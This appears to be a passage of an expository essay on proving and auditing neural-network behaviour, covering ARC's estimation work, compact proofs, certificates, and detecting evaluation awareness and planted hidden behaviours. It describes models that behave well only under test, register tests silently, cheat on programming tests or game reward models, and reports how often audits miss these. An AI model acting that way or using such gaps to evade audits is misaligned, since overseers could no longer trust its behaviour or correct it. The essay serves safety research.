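A better understanding of the model can recover some of the lost accuracy. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f + g. When y is 0, f is 0 and g is about 10, and when y is 1, f is 10 and g is about 0. Another variable, z, changes g by at most 1 in either direction. Adding the separate minimums gives 0 − 1 = −1, although the sum never falls below 9. Someone who knows that z hardly matters can first add g's average over z to f, which gives 10 in both cases, and then subtract 1. Without this step, the third proof guaranteed only 34.9%.

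Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation. The argument shows that the calculation never overstates a model's accuracy, whatever its weights. If the model works in some other way, the figure is still valid but may be too low to be useful, which is why the method is consistent with the hardness results. The proof also guarantees only average accuracy. A figure of 95.3% leaves room for errors on about 790,000 inputs, so it can't establish that a model *never* makes a particular mistake.

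### Why noise lengthens proofs

The matrix that determines attention in these models consists mostly of one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. The rest looks like noise. A short proof can use only the simple pattern if it bounds the effect of the rest.

Suppose the remainder contributes 1,000 errors of size 0.01. If their signs are random, the total error is typically about 0.3, but if they all have the same sign, it is 10. A proof must allow for a total of 10 unless it establishes what the signs are. Someone who can't explain the errors has to calculate each sign individually, which lengthens the proof by about as much as the simplification had shortened it.

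When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be tighter for models in which the simple pattern was more dominant. This makes proofs useful for grading explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 paper on explanatory virtues, treats them as a way to evaluate causal explanations found by any other method. The grade doesn't depend on which inputs a researcher tested.

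People had to devise these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines an automatic route that starts from a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several layers from a single code. The proof bounds the reconstruction error one layer at a time:

error after this layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 3 in each of ten layers, an early error can grow by a factor of 59,049. The resulting bounds were informative within a single feedforward layer but too loose to guarantee anything for whole models.

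Much of the new error arises where several features feed the same neuron. In a language model with 33 million parameters, a training penalty on such overlaps raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. Less overlap should make proofs easier, but the bounds still weren't useful for the whole model.

### Estimates that assume the noise cancels

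To make an estimate, researchers can assume that the 1,000 errors are unrelated and mostly cancel. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants to use such estimates to predict how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if nobody has seen it happen.

The 3-SAT formula shows how such an estimate works. A random assignment breaks any given clause one time in eight. If clauses failed independently, an assignment would satisfy all 400 with probability (7/8)^400, and about 8 million of the 2^100 assignments would make the formula true. Random sampling would almost never find one. But if the formula contains the eight clauses on x1, x2 and x3, the correct number is zero. The estimate will be wrong unless someone points out those clauses, which ARC calls giving it "advice". *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026)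 developed general methods for several random problems, including counting the solutions of 3-SAT formulas.

For a neural network, the calculation goes layer by layer. Suppose the inputs are independent standard Gaussians:

1. The total x1 + x2 is Gaussian with variance 2, so the average activation of ReLU(x1 + x2) is 1/√π, or about 0.56.
2. A unit in the next layer adds up many such activations, so its total is also roughly Gaussian. Its mean and variance follow from the weights and the statistics of the layer before.
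3. The algorithm corrects for the most important departures from a Gaussian and moves on to the next layer.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that its method beat sampling on feedforward networks with random weights. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, it sometimes matched the error of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though it was often slower in practice because nobody had optimised it for the hardware. It did especially well on rare events. It could sometimes estimate a probability of one in 100 million to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as a million sample runs, which would usually contain no such event.

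Trained networks are harder, because training creates relationships between units that these approximations miss. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to monitor training, record each new structure as it appears, and pass it to the estimator as advice. The plan is partly a response to obfuscation, which could make the structure impossible to recover from the finished weights. ARC acknowledges in the essay that it doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into advice.

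The advice need not make sense to people. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, because an algorithm will read it. Translating a network into terms that people understand is a very different goal.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The plan assumes that surprising behaviour always has a reason that someone could write down. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a similar principle for mathematics. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns it into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are arrangements of logic gates whose output always determines the input.

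The conjecture concerns circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits. A circuit is special if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output ends in ten zeros one time in 1,024. A random circuit should therefore have about 1,024 inputs that end in ten zeros and give outputs that do too. If the outputs were independent, the chance of having none would be about 10^−445, so a circuit is very unlikely to be special by chance.

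According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time checker that accepts some short advice for every special circuit, but accepts no advice for 99% of random circuits. The checker may wrongly accept some circuits that aren't special. If it had to reject all of those, every special circuit would have a short proof, and NP would equal coNP. The conjecture concerns only whether good advice exists, so finding it could still be infeasible.

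Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, look for a version of the conjecture about neural networks. To define what would count as a coincidence, they need random networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. They show that very wide random networks have this property if the activation function is non-linear and averages zero on Gaussian inputs. Plain ReLU doesn't qualify, because it is never negative and so its average is above zero, but ReLU minus a suitable constant does.

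### What an estimate gives up

An estimate gives up soundness, the guarantee that a result is correct. Suppose two units each fire on one input in a thousand. If they are independent, they fire together on one input in a million, but if they detect the same thing, they fire together on one in a thousand. An estimator that assumes independence in the second case will be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and nothing in its output will reveal the error.

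ARC's standard is the matching sampling principle: for any architecture and level of precision, some "mechanistic" estimator does at least as well as random sampling, on average over random instances. "Mechanistic" still has no formal definition, but such an estimator can never rely on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. For instance, it can't estimate that a model's average error is low because its error was low on 100 random inputs. This rule matters if a model might behave well only when someone is testing it.

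For about six months, ARC worked on a stronger conjecture that might have supplied one. With N samples, the squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N, so its sum over all N is infinite. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always do slightly better, enough for its squared errors to have a finite sum. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they checked in Lean. The improvement is possible for some problems, including counting the solutions of random formulas, but not for all. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues consider it only slightly bad news for the programme as a whole.

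The obvious way to test an estimator is to compare its estimates with those from a very large sample. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) describes a public contest that ARC opened in June 2026. Contestants write an algorithm that reads the weights of a random network and estimates its average output. In the first round, the networks have eight hidden layers of 256 units.

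A method that estimates averages well may still fail on very rare events. If 100 inputs are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the unit ReLU(x1 + x2 + … + x100 − 99) fires with probability exactly 1/100!, or about 10^−158. Treating the sum as Gaussian gives about 10^−64. No one could draw enough samples to detect that error, so tests of rare-event estimates also need cases like this one, with a known exact answer.

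### Networks designed for checking

Developers could also choose networks that are easier to analyse. In a weight-sparse transformer, most weights are zero, so each unit has few connections. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained such models and found small, readable circuits for simple tasks. But sparser models were less capable at a given size, and they were hard to keep readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

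Sparsity alone doesn't remove the hardness of verification. In the network that encodes a 3-SAT formula, each hidden unit is connected to at most three inputs, so about 98% of the first layer's weights are already zero. The output unit is connected to every hidden unit, but extra layers could add up those values two at a time instead. Sparsity helps in practice because a person or a program has fewer connections to follow.

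Additive models are much more restricted. The output is a sum of separate functions, each of which reads one input:

y = f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn)

If each input can vary freely within its own range, the maximum of y is the sum of the functions' maximums. Suppose there are 100 inputs and each function is a network with one hidden layer of 20 ReLUs. Each function then has at most 21 straight pieces, so a verifier checks about 2,100 pieces instead of up to 2^2000 cases. The explanation is also unique, except that constants can be moved between the functions.

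The difficulty can return if a claim covers only some combinations of inputs. Let every function be the penalty from the 3-SAT construction, which is zero only at 0 and 1. Then y is always above zero when 14x1 + 23x2 + … = 1,000, unless some subset of the numbers 14, 23 and so on adds up to exactly 1,000. Deciding whether such a subset exists is NP-hard in general.

Restricting a model to an additive form severely limits what it can compute. An additive model can't compute XOR, because y(0, 0) + y(1, 1) always equals y(0, 1) + y(1, 0), whereas XOR requires the first sum to be 0 and the second to be 2. Adding terms that depend on two inputs makes XOR possible but makes verification hard again. Suppose each input records which of two tables a guest sits at. With one term for each pair of guests who have quarrelled, the model can count how many of these pairs share a table, and finding the seating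 plan that minimises this count is NP-hard.

A less drastic option is to keep an ordinary architecture and train it to satisfy a checker, by adding the checker's error bound to the training objective. ARC tried something similar, training a small network to imitate another by reducing an estimate of the difference between them, without running either on sample inputs. The method worked but did no better than ordinary training.

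### Certificates from whoever builds the model

A network's developer may know things that make a proof easy. For example, a network might read a whole number and output 1 exactly when that number is a factor of 8,633 between 2 and 80. It never outputs 1, because 8,633 = 89 × 97 and both factors are prime. If 8,633 were replaced by a 600-digit number, an outsider might have no practical way to find its factors. A developer who made that number by multiplying two large primes could supply them, along with a proof that the network divides correctly.

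A customer or regulator could therefore require a certificate with every model and reject any model that lacks one. They wouldn't need to trust the developer, because a sound checker never accepts a proof of a false claim. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes the same arrangement in mathematics, where a small trusted program called the kernel checks proofs from untrusted sources. The compact proofs for transformers that find the largest of four numbers are a small working example of certificates for neural networks. The hardness results don't rule out requiring certificates, since nobody has to certify *every* good network, but they also don't guarantee that a capable language model with a useful certificate exists.

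Certificates are already practical for some ordinary software. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved the result correct for every possible input. Correctness is easy to define for a compression program because decompressing a compressed file should return the original. Most of what people want from a language model has no such definition.

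AI systems now write such proofs in large numbers. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, and according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% came with Lean code. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that followed in November is about 17 million lines long, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes as too much for any human to digest. Automated proof writing could remove the need to write compact proofs by hand, and it makes long proofs less of an obstacle. The worst-case theorems still hold, because speeding up the search for typical networks doesn't make it fast for every network.

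Checking a proof can also take considerable resources. According to the Xena post, compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem required a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The checker must be sound, too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrated a bug, since fixed, that made Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem.

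Someone must also check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. In about 38 of the OpenAI papers with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In a statement about a network, a typo could define the input region as "every x above 1 and below 0". No input qualifies, so Lean will correctly accept a proof that the network never misbehaves there.

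## Showing that a mechanism is present and showing that one is absent

Certificates and estimates usually concern a network's outputs. Safety researchers also want to know about mechanisms inside it, such as one that detects when someone is testing the model. A model with such a mechanism might behave well only during tests, which would make the test results poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

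The claims that this mechanism is present and that it is absent have different logical forms:

- **Present:** for *some* input and *some* encoding, the network uses that encoding to register a test.
- **Absent:** for *every* input and *every* encoding, it does not.

An encoding is any way of storing information in the activations, such as a direction in one layer or a pattern across several. Finding one encoding of a piece of information shows that it is present, but failed searches show that it is absent only if together they cover every possible encoding. Similarly, a yes answer to a problem in NP means that some example exists, while a yes answer to a problem in coNP means that no counterexample exists.

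### Evidence that a model recognises tests

A common first step is to build a probe. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) averaged a layer's activations over test prompts and over ordinary prompts, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction for "this is a test". It built 480 probes from six datasets and 80 layers, then compared the best ones with random directions and with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens. Without these comparisons, a probe that only detects long prompts could be mistaken for one that detects tests.

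An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model represents it as a sign of a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a fuller case. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one copy of a model turns an activation vector into text and another turns the text back into a vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction.

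Researchers applied an NLA to Claude Opus 4.6 during a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. In one run the model declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA's output included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

That sentence alone is weak evidence, because NLAs also produce false claims. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the true account of an activation beat accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat versions of itself with one to four falsified claims only 56% to 64% of the time. One reason, according to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), is that the training doesn't penalise a false addition that leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

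Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore varied how much each situation resembled a test and checked whether the NLA's readings changed accordingly:

- The NLA flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, including seven where the model never mentioned being tested.
- On six tests, strengthening a separately derived "this is a test" direction raised the rate, and weakening it lowered the rate.
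- Rewriting the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, though some differences were within the noise.

This is good evidence that Opus 4.6 sometimes registers a test without mentioning it. It doesn't show how much this changes the model's behaviour.

### Evidence that it does not

If the NLA had found nothing, that would have been much weaker evidence of absence. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test. The researchers had read only 50 of the several thousand tokens in each response, but the NLA found no sign of suspicion even in tokens next to the open remark.

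A negative result can also depend on where in a model researchers look. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that read a prompt's last token. In five models they worked best in the middle to late layers, but in a sixth they were near chance everywhere except the first few layers. The researchers therefore also tried averaging over all the prompt's tokens.

Sometimes a mechanism isn't active during the search. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) studied models that give hints about a secret word without saying it. One model's secret word, "smile", was readable in layers 30 to 37 while the model gave hints. But *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) points out that a model can refuse a direct question about its secret without retrieving it, so in many runs the secret isn't there to be read.

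Proving that information is absent requires ruling out every possible encoding of it. This is possible if the information is gone, as in the XOR network's hidden layer, where the activations are the same whichever of the two inputs was on. Such a proof is rarely possible for transformers. Sutter and colleagues showed that, rounding aside, transformers almost surely give different inputs different activations in every layer, even with random weights. Some function of those activations therefore separates tests from ordinary prompts, even in an untrained network. A useful claim of absence has to be that the model doesn't *use* the difference.

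One could try to prove this from the outputs. Suppose a verifier proved that adding certain signs that the model is being tested to a prompt never changes its answer. Then no mechanism that responds to those signs could affect the answer, however the network encoded them. But someone would have to list the signs, and the proof would have to cover every prompt.

### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

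Failing to find a test-recognition feature in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary doesn't show that the model lacks one, because the feature could be in the part of the model's activations that the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct.

That remainder can be much larger than the usual score suggests. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a few enormous activations can put up to 99.9% of a layer's variance along a single direction. Their autoencoder for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. The variance outside that direction was only about 0.11% of the total, so the third that the autoencoder missed was only about 0.04% of the total.

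Across the models they tested, autoencoders with 64 active features left 12% to 33% of this other variance unexplained. Handling the dominant direction separately reduced the unexplained share for Qwen to about 22%, but made little difference for most other models. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated left 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained.

The error in a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction is partly systematic. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear function of the original activations can predict about half of the error vector, and that larger autoencoders mostly do poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones.

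An autoencoder can explain nearly all of a layer's variance and still miss a rare feature. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000, and its squared strength when active is a tenth of the layer's total variance. The feature accounts for only about 0.001% of the variance, so an autoencoder that explains 99.99% could miss it completely. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested for this kind of failure on synthetic data with known features. Four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 43% of the features, mainly the most active ones.

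Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, asks how anyone could know that they hadn't missed a deceptive circuit, and whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough. One commenter on the post suggested running only the part of the model that people understand, which would leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another replied that autoencoder reconstructions could still carry hidden information in the exact strengths of their features, or in features that don't quite mean what people think.

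### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can measure how often a search fails by planting a behaviour in a model and then searching for it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

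With only a chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without reading any activations. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it for some harder groups.

Some white-box searches found behaviours that chat alone usually missed. The agent discovered one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. In another case, the autoencoder found features about programming problems in a model that cheats on programming tests, but the agent failed to work out what those features meant.

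An earlier audit used a model with the planted objective of doing whatever it believed would score well with the reward model, the system that grades answers during training. Three of four human teams found the objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave a similar task to AI agents. Agents with an NLA could find the objective without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual symptoms, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for their common cause. NLAs trained on a later layer also missed the cause.

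Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better audits. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that every score improved early in training, but that long training could make NLAs worse at some auditing tasks.

### How much a clean result should reassure

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden problem, and an audit misses 42% of problems, as the best tool in AuditBench did. For simplicity, suppose also that it raises no false alarms. Then 942 models pass, and 42 of them have a problem. A clean result lowers the probability of a problem from 10% to 42/942, or about 4.5%.

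A second audit with the same miss rate helps most if its misses are unrelated to those of the first:

| Audits passed | Problems missed | Probability of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% |
| One | 42 | 4.5% |
| Two, with independent misses | 18 | 1.9% |
| Two, where the second misses 80% of what the first missed | 34 | 3.6% |
| Two, with identical misses | 42 | 4.5% |

AuditBench suggests that misses are correlated, because some models are hard for every tool. Average success was 51.3% on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. Suppose that half of the 100 problems are as easy as the first group and half are as hard as the second, and that misses are independent within each half. Ten audits with these success rates would all miss about four problems, nearly all of them hard ones. Using the average miss rate for all 100 problems and assuming independence would give an estimate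 of only one.

These miss rates may not apply to real audits. The AuditBench agent always submitted ten guesses and never had to decide whether a model was clean. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

### The debate over safety decisions

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei called for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding problems such as lying or power-seeking. He argued that behaviour is unreliable evidence of deceit, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is an unreliable way to find terrorists. He bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within 5 to 10 years, and announced Anthropic's goal of using it to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

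That forecast is based on the field's recent progress and doesn't conflict with the worst-case theorems, since a scan can find most problems without being sound and complete for every network. Amodei also hopes to systematically block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. That goal is much more demanding because it covers every prompt.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that anyone can compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They argue that compression loses unusual cases, where the risks often are. There are far fewer one-kilobyte texts than terabyte-sized models, so most such models can't have an exact description that short. But showing that one mechanism is present doesn't require describing the whole model. The argument is stronger against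 claims of absence, because the mechanism could be in a case the explanation leaves out.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's other main argument is the field's record. For example, maps meant to show which parts of an image influenced a classifier barely changed when researchers randomised some of its layers. A months-long study of a model with 70 billion parameters found units involved in one task, but those units worked less well when the format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. These results are good reasons to distrust particular methods, but they don't show that better ones are impossible. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study and control patterns across many neurons, but failing to find such a pattern wouldn't prove that it is absent either.

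Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that any current approach will make safeguards for superintelligent systems highly reliable (say, 99.9% likely to prevent a catastrophe). Nanda's reasons include superposition, errors in the tools, and the difficulty of being confident about complex systems. These reasons come mostly from experience, and Nanda accepts that large numbers of AI researchers might find a better approach. Interpretability can still help if its errors differ from those of behavioural tests, as in the calculation with two audits.

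In a later interview, *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said he no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, though he didn't expect anything else to guarantee it either. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) describes how his team then prioritized work it could test on current models over complete reverse-engineering.

Recommendations from 2026 are similarly practical. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to include NLA-based checks for unspoken test awareness in pre-release audits. They also suggest using NLAs to generate hypotheses about a model's behaviour and other methods to check them. They advise against reading the rate of flagged transcripts as the probability that a model believes it is being tested. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend trying auditing tools on many kinds of models, because nobody knows which kinds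 best resemble future ones.

The theorems support part of the case against guarantees. If NP and coNP differ, some well-behaved networks have no short certificate of their good behaviour, and under cryptographic assumptions some networks contain behaviours that no efficient observer can find. But no theorem gives the rate at which an audit of trained models misses mechanisms that are present. Researchers have to measure that rate, and it can change with a new tool or model.
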